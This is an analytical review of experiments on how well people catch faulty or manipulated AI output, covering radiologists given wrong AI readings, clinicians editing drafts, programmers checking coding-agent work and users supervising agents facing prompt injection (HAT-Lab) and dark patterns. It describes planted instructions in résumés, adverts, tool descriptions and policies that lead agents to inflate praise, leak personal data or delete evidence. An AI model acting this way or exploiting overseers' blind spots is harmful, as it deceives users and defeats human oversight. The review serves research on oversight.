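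Newer forgeries can be easier to detect than older ones. The radiologists who judged mammograms in 2021 had lower sensitivity on average than those who judged X-rays and scans in 2026. One likely reason is that the altered mammograms were real apart from the changes, while many of the later fakes were entirely artificial. How much of the original image a forger keeps may affect detection as much as the age of the tool.

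Findings about the size of pixel changes should stay valid longer, because human eyesight doesn't change with each new model. But the blended patches show that a better method can hide a change that would otherwise be obvious.

### Why side-by-side tests overstate detection

Wang and colleagues took the edited X-rays that their radiologists had missed, placed each next to a real X-ray of the same disease, and asked the radiologists which of the two was AI-generated. The radiologists chose correctly in 79% of pairs with images from the OpenAI model and 84% of pairs with images from the Google model.

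Those figures look like a dramatic improvement on the 34% of edited images that the radiologists had caught one at a time. But a radiologist who has to choose one image from each pair can't miss a fake by being cautious, and guessing alone gives 50%. Signal detection theory predicts the share of correct choices from a person's sensitivity:

share correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

With a hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, d′ is about 1.02, and the formula gives 76%. Someone with the same ability to tell fakes from real images could therefore score 34% in one test and 76% in the other. Comparing the images probably helped too, because the pairs contained only fakes that the radiologist had already missed, and those should have been harder than average to spot.

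The bird survey may have helped participants in a similar but weaker way, since they saw five versions of each photograph and could compare them from memory. A person checking an image in ordinary work usually has no clean copy beside it and no guarantee that exactly one of two images is fake. The blended patch's 4.2% is therefore a stronger reason for concern than the other patch's 94.5% is for reassurance.

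Hospitals sometimes have a patient's earlier images and clinical notes to compare with a new scan. Zhou and colleagues expect that these records would help a radiologist realise that someone had substituted an entirely different image. The records would probably help less with an added tumour, because real tumours also appear between scans.

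## Experiments on catching wrong AI output

An overseer who never sees a manipulated input, or fails to notice the manipulation, has another chance to catch the problem by checking the output, like the hiring manager who sees only an odd ranking of candidates. If tiny changes to an X-ray make the software miss a tumour, a radiologist looking at the same image can still see the tumour.

Checking the output exposes a manipulated input only if the output looks wrong, and an attacker has good reason to make it look right. People may barely read output that agrees with them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), researchers hid an attention test inside an AI system's explanation of its advice, and 87% of the participants who saw the explanation failed the test. In every case the AI had recommended the option the participant had already picked. The researchers concede that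 they hid the test too well, so the figure is weak evidence about more visible text.

Checking a result can also mean redoing the work. Comparing a flight's date with a calendar takes seconds, but checking the summary of a long contract requires reading the contract. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people defer to AI output more as it becomes harder to corroborate. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the task alone.

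In the experiments below, researchers usually planted the errors in the AI's output, though in a few studies the AI made them on its own. None of the errors came from an attack. An attacker could choose errors that are harder to spot, or have an agent do something harmful while still returning a correct result. Experiments with users of compromised agents test more directly whether people notice an attack.

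### Monitoring automation that usually works

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before language models existed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed low, stayed high, or switched between low and high every ten minutes.

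After about 20 minutes, people who had other tasks and the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. People who use an AI agent usually have other work too, and their agent tends to behave much the same from day to day, which is closer to the constant routine.

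Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem that the system didn't flag (an error of omission). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that both kinds of error affect experts and novices, individuals and teams, and that training and instructions can't prevent them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, says the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, notes that researchers have also found automation bias in people doing only one task, perhaps because the output was hard to verify.

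### Radiologists given wrong AI readings

In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

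| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got more than half the mammograms wrong.

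The radiologists never rated these mammograms without a suggestion, so some of their mistakes may have had nothing to do with the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the percentages to ordinary practice, because the experiment didn't use a real product and the suggestions were wrong unusually often. The frequent errors probably make the result too optimistic about oversight, because a radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40 has many more chances to grow suspicious than one whose software is almost always right.

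A British study published in July 2026 provided the missing comparison. Yan Chen's team had ten readers examine the same mammograms twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same study, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

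The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median hit rate on these was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. Readers also made slightly fewer fixations per second when the AI had missed a cancer (0.44, compared with 0.47), but that change seems too small to explain such a large fall in detection.

On 14 healthy cases where the tool had marked something suspicious, the readers' false-alarm rate fell from 79% to 61%, whereas automation bias would predict a rise. Perhaps readers treated the tool's low suspicion scores as reassurance. In one healthy case, the tool showed three marks with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who reported something suspicious fell from six to two. Alternatively, readers may have adopted a stricter criterion in the second round, which would reduce both hits and false alarms.

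The AI's false alarms misled less experienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the relevant scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when it had wrongly marked an aneurysm. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

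In a separate study from Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists made a decision, saw a deliberately wrong AI recommendation, and could then change their minds. This design separates mistakes people would have made anyway from correct judgements they changed because of the AI. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in about a third of cases.

These results limit how much a hospital can rely on the radiologist as a backup against adversarial images. If an attacker hides a tumour from the software but leaves it visible to people, the radiologist is in much the same position as Chen's readers were with the cancers the AI had missed, and is less likely to report the tumour because the software didn't flag it.

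### Clinicians editing AI drafts

A clinician can judge an AI-drafted message to a patient from their own knowledge, without redoing much work. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied nine eye surgeons in India who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by hand, and a third revised a draft by giving instructions to the AI.

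Surgeons who could edit by hand changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. They fixed some serious errors, such as a claim that nobody would put a needle in the patient's eye. But they told the researchers that they often left advice alone if it was "not completely wrong". One surgeon left in advice to wait a week before washing hair, but would have said two weeks.

Nearly all the time saved came from drafts that the surgeons accepted unchanged. Writing an answer took 52 seconds on average, and handling a draft took 28. Editing a draft took 50 seconds, almost as long as writing from scratch. Since the surgeons edited about 24% of drafts, they must have spent about 21 seconds on average on each of the others, which is long enough to read some 60 words but not to look much up.

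Accepting most drafts may have been reasonable. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated 14 handwritten answers as harmful, compared with seven edited drafts and five drafts revised by instruction. Sharma and colleagues didn't plant errors, so they can't say what share of the faulty drafts the surgeons caught.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a small audit of 50 AI-drafted notes, a rare case where the error is known. The auditors found one invented entry, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the entry, and the least experienced one left it in. The auditors also found six omissions. Physicians writing the same notes by hand left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases, so most of these omissions were probably minor.

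Important omissions are harder to catch than invented entries, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) explains that a busy clinician has to answer the patient's message and also run through another mental checklist. Someone who tampered with a record so that a draft left out a warning would exploit that difficulty. The radiologists in *CT-GAN* had similar trouble with removed tumours.

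### Programmers judging AI-written assertions

Software allows a cleaner test because researchers can establish whether code is right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. Each programmer judged ten assertions, half of which were wrong.

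The programmers, whose only task was to look for mistakes, recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, their hit rate was 49% and their false-alarm rate 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.62 and a criterion of about 0.33. This means they were poor at telling right from wrong and also leaned towards accepting. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 62% of the wrong assertions and rejected about 38% of the correct ones.

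Plain English explanations didn't help overall. Programmers were less accurate with inaccurate or incomplete explanations than with good ones, and more confident than with no explanation. People also tended to accept wrong output before language models existed. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research on spreadsheets in which people were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Just seeing the spreadsheet produce numbers made them more confident in it.

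### A coding agent with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they can investigate an agent's work instead of just judging it. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks while smart glasses recorded their gaze. The agent wrote the code, and participants had to make sure it passed a set of automatic checks before submitting it. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

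The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two it had an obvious defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions and couldn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

One task was to total each member's charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled amounts. The silently defective code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A participant had to read the code carefully or try a more specific test, such as a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

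One participant did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 tasks to analyse. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%. The table shows how far they got in each round of the experiment.

| What participants did | All 71 tasks | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required ones | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
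| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it after going through these stages | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Laziness explains few of the 43 misses, since participants relied on the required checks alone in only six. In 23, their extra checks were too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In five, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't understand what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

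The most common failure was not knowing what to check. Participants usually had to create the evidence themselves, whereas in the gorilla experiments it was on the screen and people only had to notice it. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, tried it, and found the defect. Another ran the checks, saw them pass and assumed the code was correct. If an overseer records only that they "tested the output", nobody can tell whether they looked for cases the checks had missed or just ran the checks.

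### Confidence, time and detection

Participants rated their confidence that the final code met all the requirements from 1 to 5. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they chose 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the silent defect than when they had missed it (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second), so an employer could learn very little from these ratings alone about which code was safe.

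Participants' confidence didn't match the difficulty of the tasks well either. In the hardest task, the agent wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, and only one participant in 12 fixed the error, yet average confidence was 4.08. The programmers in the assertion experiment were also about equally confident, at roughly 4 out of 5, whether the assertion was right or wrong.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions produced more useful answers. Their ratings averaged 4.14 for silent defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten gave a higher thoroughness rating to the one they caught. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing the same person's answers, since people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't check more than others did.

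Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of that difference must be repair time, since only those who found the defect had to fix it, so it doesn't follow that five more minutes of checking would have helped the others. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart rate and other body measurements didn't distinguish the two groups, and eye movements didn't do so reliably.

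*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people offered AI advice were much less likely to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more likely to override the advice, but they still said "I don't know" less often than usual. This matters for oversight because "I don't know" may be the most useful answer an overseer can give when they can't verify a result.

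### After a visible failure

Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly renews people's scrutiny and that a single success may be enough to end it. They call this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive because the second group contained just six people.

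There are further reasons to be cautious about the 9% rate. Participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the obvious defect in the same round. If scrutiny had simply returned to normal after a success, the rate should have fallen to about 39%, not 9%. Either the correct task made participants more trusting than they were at the start, or the six people were unrepresentative. The paper also gives an overall detection rate of 40% for the 35 silent defects that followed an obvious one, which implies 14 detections, but the two groups add up to 13. One extra detection in the group of 11 tasks would double that group's rate.

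*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different task. After the AI had apparently made an obvious mistake, people adjusted their view in response to its next recommendation in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But people who seldom listened to the AI also contributed most of the apparent mistakes, because the researchers identified mistakes partly by whether a participant had kept their original view. Neither experiment establishes how long the effect lasts.

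### Skill, feedback and too little trust

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Knowing how to program apparently helped, which fits the radiology results, but experience delegating tasks to AI agents made no detectable difference.

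Participants also improved within a single session. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% in that round to 51.4% in the second. They didn't make extra checks more often. The clearest gain was in recognising defects, which they did in 19 of 35 tasks, up from 11 of 36.

That is encouraging, but the second round no longer surprised participants much. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect "a trap in the questions". A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, so being suspicious soon helped. Overseers at work seldom get such feedback or encounter errors so often.

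Reviewers can remove many errors when they know what the result should say. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can compare the draft with what they remember of the conversation, an advantage that someone checking an agent's research on an unfamiliar subject doesn't have.

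Some people trust AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model as they worked through written cases. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have dismissed good answers or not known how to get them.

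*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) shows more directly that people reject good advice. Participants knew that the AI's recommendations were 85% accurate. One group was designed to make participants worry about how they looked to others. They followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and when they substituted their own answers, they were right only about 25% of the time. Their overall score fell by 2.7 points. A supervisor who saw only how often these participants overruled the AI might have thought they were the more careful group.

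## Experiments on people supervising AI agents that meet manipulated content

In the experiments with radiologists and programmers, the AI made mistakes without being attacked. A few recent experiments have exposed people to attacks on AI agents or to web pages designed to mislead. In some, participants worked with an agent or watched one. In others, they did an agent's task by hand, which is only indirect evidence of how well they might supervise one.

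### HAT-Lab

Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab, a platform on which people do realistic jobs with an AI agent that an attack has turned against them. They recruited 303 paid participants through Prolific. About half used AI models every day, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person did three of nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, using a working inbox, PDF résumés and other props. The attacks worked 98.9% of the time when the researchers tested them on the AI model they used.

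Each participant received one of three warnings. The weakest was a notice at the start, much like a cookie banner. The middle one was an icon and a short reminder beside every response from the agent. The strongest was a dialog box that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped the work until the person acknowledged it. The table shows how often people answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

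| Warning | People | Tasks | Tasks in which the person noticed something | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 183 | 549 | 47 | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside each response | 60 | 180 | 36 | 20.0% |
| Alert that stopped the work | 60 | 180 | 45 | 25.0% |

Even people who received the strongest warning reported nothing odd in three quarters of their tasks. They may have closed the warning box without reading it, or they may have read it, looked at the output and decided the output was fine.

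Both warnings that appeared during the work did much better than the notice at the start, which only 24% of people noticed. The difference between the reminder and the alert was nine tasks out of 180, which chance could easily explain. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that a warning has to interrupt people to be effective.

Far fewer people could say what had happened. Participants correctly described the attack in 2.7% of tasks with the weakest warning and apparently in 17.2% with the strongest. If the warning named the problem, some participants may have just repeated the warning.

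### Problems with the HAT-Lab figures

Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is almost certainly a share of tasks, because no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, while 47 tasks out of 549 does. If the three percentages were shares of participants, they would add up to only about 43 people, but the researchers report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something. With the weakest warning, the 47 tasks could have come from anywhere between 16 and 47 people, so between 9% and 26% of that group noticed at least one attack. The rate per task is more useful to an organisation that wants to stop each attack.

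The group sizes are also inconsistent. The method describes three randomly assigned groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results use groups of 183, 60 and 60. The published overall rate of 14.1% fits only the unequal groups, since equal ones would give about 18%. Random assignment to equal groups would almost never produce such an uneven split. If the researchers recruited some groups later or in a different way, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

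A bigger problem is that all nine scenarios contained an attack. Participants did no clean tasks, except in the rare runs where an attack failed, so there is no false-alarm rate. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the higher rates with stronger warnings come partly from a looser criterion, because people who have just seen an alert about suspicious output have an obvious reason to say that something was questionable. People with a d′ of only 0.5 could produce both the 8.6% and the 25% if they flagged about 3% of clean tasks after the weak warning and 12% after the strong one.

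The timing of the question is also unclear. According to the description of the procedure, participants answered it after all three tasks. But in the sample questionnaire for the cover-letter scenario, the question covers only that scenario, and a later item reveals that one letter contained manipulated content. If participants filled in such a questionnaire after each task, they did their second and third tasks knowing that the study involved attacks. That should have made them more suspicious, so the rate for people who had no such warning could be lower than 8.6%.

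The same item also weakens Li and colleagues' conclusion that there is an "awareness-action gap", in which people know that a task is risky but act no more safely. Their main example is the medical scenario, where participants rated the severity 4.33 out of 5 but noticed only 7.3% of attacks. In the sample questionnaire, however, people rate the severity after reading what the attack was, so a high rating doesn't show that they were aware of the danger while they worked.

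### What HAT-Lab participants could have seen

Most of the planted content in HAT-Lab was invisible to participants. The next table summarises what a person could have noticed in each scenario.

| Scenario | Could the person read the planted content? | Sign of the attack in the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | No, it was hidden in a job advert | A word in a foreign spelling |
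| Choosing a job candidate | No, it was hidden in a résumé | Inflated praise for one candidate |
| Writing a medical report | No, it was hidden in a depression questionnaire | A risk score far too high for the patient |
| Assessing a candidate's code | Yes, if they read the comments in the code | A flawed assessment |
| Answering a question from the web | Unclear, it was on a page the agent read | Invented citations |
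| Choosing a software package | Unclear, it was in the agent's reference material | A package name that resembled a genuine one |
| Booking an appointment and a flight | There was none, since the agent mixed up two tasks | Health details in the flight booking |
| Answering email | Yes, until the agent deleted the message | A reply containing personal information, also deleted |
| Comparing fares for a ride | No, it was in the description of a tool the agent used | One company's fare was $10 too high |

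HAT-Lab is therefore mainly a test of whether people notice odd output, like the experiments on wrong AI advice. Its results give little evidence of how often people notice manipulated input in plain view. Only the code and email scenarios clearly gave participants access to readable planted text, and people did poorly in those too. With the weakest warning, they noticed something in 9.3% of the email tasks. In the code assessments, technical professionals noticed something 9.1% of the time and other participants 13.5%. These figures don't show whether anyone read the planted text, because the question was about the agent's output.

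### Easy and costly checks

The strongest warning helped much more in some scenarios than in others. The share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for fares and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since a person can check a letter or a search result at a glance but has to do some work to verify a price or an email.

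That is plausible, and it agrees with the evidence that people rely less on AI when its output is easy to verify. But the researchers didn't measure the effort, and the 60 people who received the alert were spread over three sets of scenarios, so each of these percentages probably represents about 20 people. If so, the alert led to 8 and 10 detections in the scenarios that were easy to check and 3 in each of those that were harder to check. The scenarios also differed in how much evidence was left to check. A strange spelling stays in the letter, but the email agent deleted both the malicious message and its own reply, so people who saw the alert couldn't go back to them.

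### Technical experts

Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox". With each of the three warnings, technical professionals noticed attacks slightly less often than other participants.

| Warning | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each response | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that stopped the work | 22.2% | 26.5% |

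In the scenario about choosing a software package, none of the professionals noticed anything wrong, while 8.1% of the other participants did. The researchers suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but trust the process that produced it.

The differences are too small to support much of a theory. Across all three warnings, the professionals noticed something in about 44 of 357 tasks (12%) and the others in about 84 of 552 (15%), a gap that chance could explain. The two groups may also have done different tasks, because the researchers gave the set with the medical and coding scenarios to people with relevant backgrounds. In contrast, Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers fixed more of the silent defects when working with a coding agent. The two results may not conflict, because programming skill directly helps people find bugs but doesn't necessarily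 help them suspect that someone has tampered with a document. HAT-Lab still gives reason to doubt that technical staff are naturally good at catching attacks on agents.

People who noticed an attack had started the study with slightly less trust in AI than the rest (3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.96), and more of them had experienced problems with it before (81%, compared with 65%). People's confidence in spotting problems made no difference to whether they noticed an attack, and neither did how often they said they checked AI output.

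Some of the stronger predictors are harder to interpret because they come from answers participants gave after the task. People who said they had relied on their own judgement noticed something in 19.6% of tasks, which implies a rate of about 11% for everyone else. Those who rated the agent's output as inconsistent with their expectations noticed something 24% of the time, compared with 7% for the rest. But somebody who had just spotted a strange result would probably call it inconsistent and say they had used their judgement. Li and colleagues interpret these answers as signs of a "security mindset", but the answers may partly result from noticing.

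### Warnings that raise trust

Among people who noticed nothing, those who saw reminders or alerts often reported a larger rise in trust than those who saw only the initial notice. One IT professional said the alert made them more aware of threats, "which improved my overall sense of safety". People seem to have taken the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. If so, an organisation that adds warnings could end up with users who trust the agent more but still miss most attacks.

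HAT-Lab had no group without a warning, so it can't show how trust would have changed without one. The interruptions don't seem to have annoyed anyone much. People who received the alert and noticed nothing rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, higher than people in the other two groups who noticed nothing. But they did only three tasks. A user who meets such alerts all day might find them less pleasant and stop reading them.

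### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared people working alone with people supervising an agent. The study used dark patterns, which are interface designs that push people into choices they didn't intend, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. These designs usually target people, but they can also steer an agent, and a person can see most of them.

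Twenty-two people each went through 16 tasks on imitation shopping, social media and video sites, and each site contained one of 16 manipulative designs. They did eight tasks themselves, and for the other eight they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, with its written plan shown beside its actions. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation.

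When supervising, people avoided the manipulation more often in 10 of the 16 designs, equally often in four and less often in two. Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to be manipulated in 14 of the 16, which is true only if the four ties count as improvements. The average avoidance rate across the designs rose from 72% to 85% with supervision. Each design's rate comes from only about 10 to 12 people, so one person can change it by eight to ten percentage points.

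Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. In the researchers' earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, a supervisor could avoid those 11 by letting the video play. The table separates them from the five where Operator left the decision to the person.

| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
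|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked to share data | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Subscription that requires sharing data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Data-sharing clause buried in the terms | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Pop-up that demands an account | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of the 11 designs Operator avoided by itself | 89.9% | 98.4% |

People did better as supervisors on four of the five, so supervision may have helped even where the agent didn't decide for them. Participants were also quick to stop the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This caution protected them whether or not they identified the manipulation. But every website contained a manipulative design, so the experiment can't show how often participants would also have stopped a harmless task.

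Although people avoided more of the designs when supervising, they seemed to notice fewer of them. After each task, participants were asked what they had noticed, and they reported no manipulation 66% of the time when supervising and 59% of the time when working alone. With 176 tasks of each kind, that difference could be due to chance, but the interviews make it more believable. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent chose, and so missed false scarcity claims or emotional language on the others. Two looked only at the browser tab the agent had opened. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

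Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. It resembles inattentional blindness, except that people were following the agent's path instead of basketball passes. The display made it worse because people had to spend time working out what the agent was doing, which left less time to examine the page. Eight people described switching back and forth between the plan and the actions, often missing steps that went by too quickly, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

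An owner who doesn't notice a manipulation is protected only while the agent behaves well. In their notes on why people succeeded as supervisors, the researchers recorded 17 instances in which the person hadn't noticed the manipulative design. If the agent had fallen for it, the same person would have watched it happen without intervening. Operator was also the most cautious of the six agents the researchers tested, and a newer agent that pauses less often could produce worse results with equally attentive supervisors.

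### People who did the task themselves

Three further studies are often relevant to arguments about supervision, although their participants didn't supervise anything. In the fine-print study by Chen and colleagues, 39 people from the United States did web tasks, such as looking up a flight, using an invented person's details, including a name, address and insurance number. The study's instructions told them to avoid privacy violations. One task included the privacy policy whose planted instructions asked for information the task didn't need.

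Thirty-eight of the 39 (97.4%) accepted the policy, and 35 (89.7%) also entered inappropriate information. All six agents that faced the same pages did better, following the planted instructions in 18% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

Chen and colleagues take the 97.4% as a sign that people trust agents too much and that human oversight offers little protection. The experiment is better evidence of weak oversight than of excessive trust, because the participants weren't using an agent. They clicked "agree" on a privacy policy, which people do every day without reading. The researchers recorded clicks and typed text but didn't ask whether anyone had noticed the instructions, and they acknowledge that they can't confirm how attentively people read. Some participants may have seen the request and complied because the details were invented. Still, a supervisor who usually accepts policies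 without reading them would probably approve this one when an agent reached it.

The study also gives two very different results for the switch that enrols users in a paid membership by default. According to the text, 35.9% of people fell for it, which the researchers cite as evidence that people are more cautious than agents. The results table gives 76.9%, slightly higher than the figure for Operator. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study can't support a claim either way about how people handle such defaults.

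*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic setting, inserting manipulative designs into real websites while people used them. Twenty-nine young, mostly well-educated people came to a university for what the researchers called a simulated online shopping experiment and did 10 to 20 tasks each. They avoided 67.5% of the designs, about the same as the five AI agents, which avoided between 62% and 68%.

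*DECEPTICON (2025)* reports a similar result from a larger experiment, in which 200 people used the same interface as the agents. On tasks from real websites, manipulative designs succeeded against them 33.4% of the time. The two experiments used different designs and definitions, so the close match may be partly coincidence, but both suggest that an ordinary web user avoids about two thirds of manipulative designs.

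Results for individual designs varied widely around that average. In the study by Guo and colleagues, people avoided every design that made the unwanted option more prominent, and more than 85% of guilt-inducing buttons, pop-up advertisements, fake popularity claims and false demands to download an app. They avoided only 60% of disguised advertisements, 47% of confusingly worded choices, 44% of options selected in advance and 18% of designs that hid a fee or other information behind a link. People were much better at avoiding designs that pressured them than designs that worked only if they failed to read something. An instruction planted in a long document is more like the second kind.

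Before revealing the purpose of the study, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and why there were so many pop-ups, protection plans and offers. Twenty-five of the 29 thought these came from the websites, so they had seen at least some of the planted material and found it normal. The other four suspected that the researchers had added the pop-ups and offers. One explained that the designs looked similar across different sites, a clue that someone who sees a planted item only once would not have.

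The interviews also show that people can avoid manipulation without thinking about it. One participant said their instinct was to close anything that popped up, "even if it's good for me". An overseer with that habit would dismiss genuine security warnings along with planted pop-ups.

### What each study counted as noticing

The headline numbers from these studies range from 2.7% to 85%, largely because they measure different things.

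| Study | What people did | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Worked with a compromised agent | Answering "yes" or "unsure" about anything odd | 8.6% to 25% of tasks |
| Li and colleagues | The same | Describing the attack correctly | 2.7% of tasks with the weakest warning |
| Tang and colleagues | Watched recordings of an agent | Not saying that they had noticed no manipulation | 34% of answers |
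| Tang and colleagues | The same | Avoiding the unwanted outcome | 85%, averaged over 16 designs |
| Chen and colleagues | Did the task themselves | Refusing a malicious privacy policy | 1 of 39 people |
| Guo and colleagues | Did the task themselves | Avoiding the unwanted outcome | 67.5% of designs |

Avoiding a manipulation is a poor measure of noticing it, because people can avoid one by luck or preference. In the study with recordings, people counted as avoiding a false claim that a product was nearly sold out if they bought a different product, even if they just wanted cheaper staples. When people worked alone, the researchers attributed 47 successes to personal preference and only 22 to recognising that the site was trying to deceive them.

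People can also recognise a manipulation and go along with it. *AI Watchdog (2026)*, an experiment on manipulative chatbots, therefore lets participants click to flag messages they find manipulative and separately records whether they follow the chatbot's advice. An experiment on overseers could likewise record whether the person flagged the planted text and whether they stopped the agent. None of the studies in the table recorded both for the same task and also included tasks with nothing planted in them.

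### Supervision of a running agent

People in HAT-Lab used a live agent but mostly couldn't see the planted content. Those who watched Operator could see the manipulative designs, but they were watching a recording and had little else to do during the experiment. People can be much less attentive when they supervise agents in everyday life. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another gave the agent a prompt, did something else and came back only to look at the result. Someone watching a video on another screen won't notice an instruction on a page the agent is reading, even if it is clearly visible.

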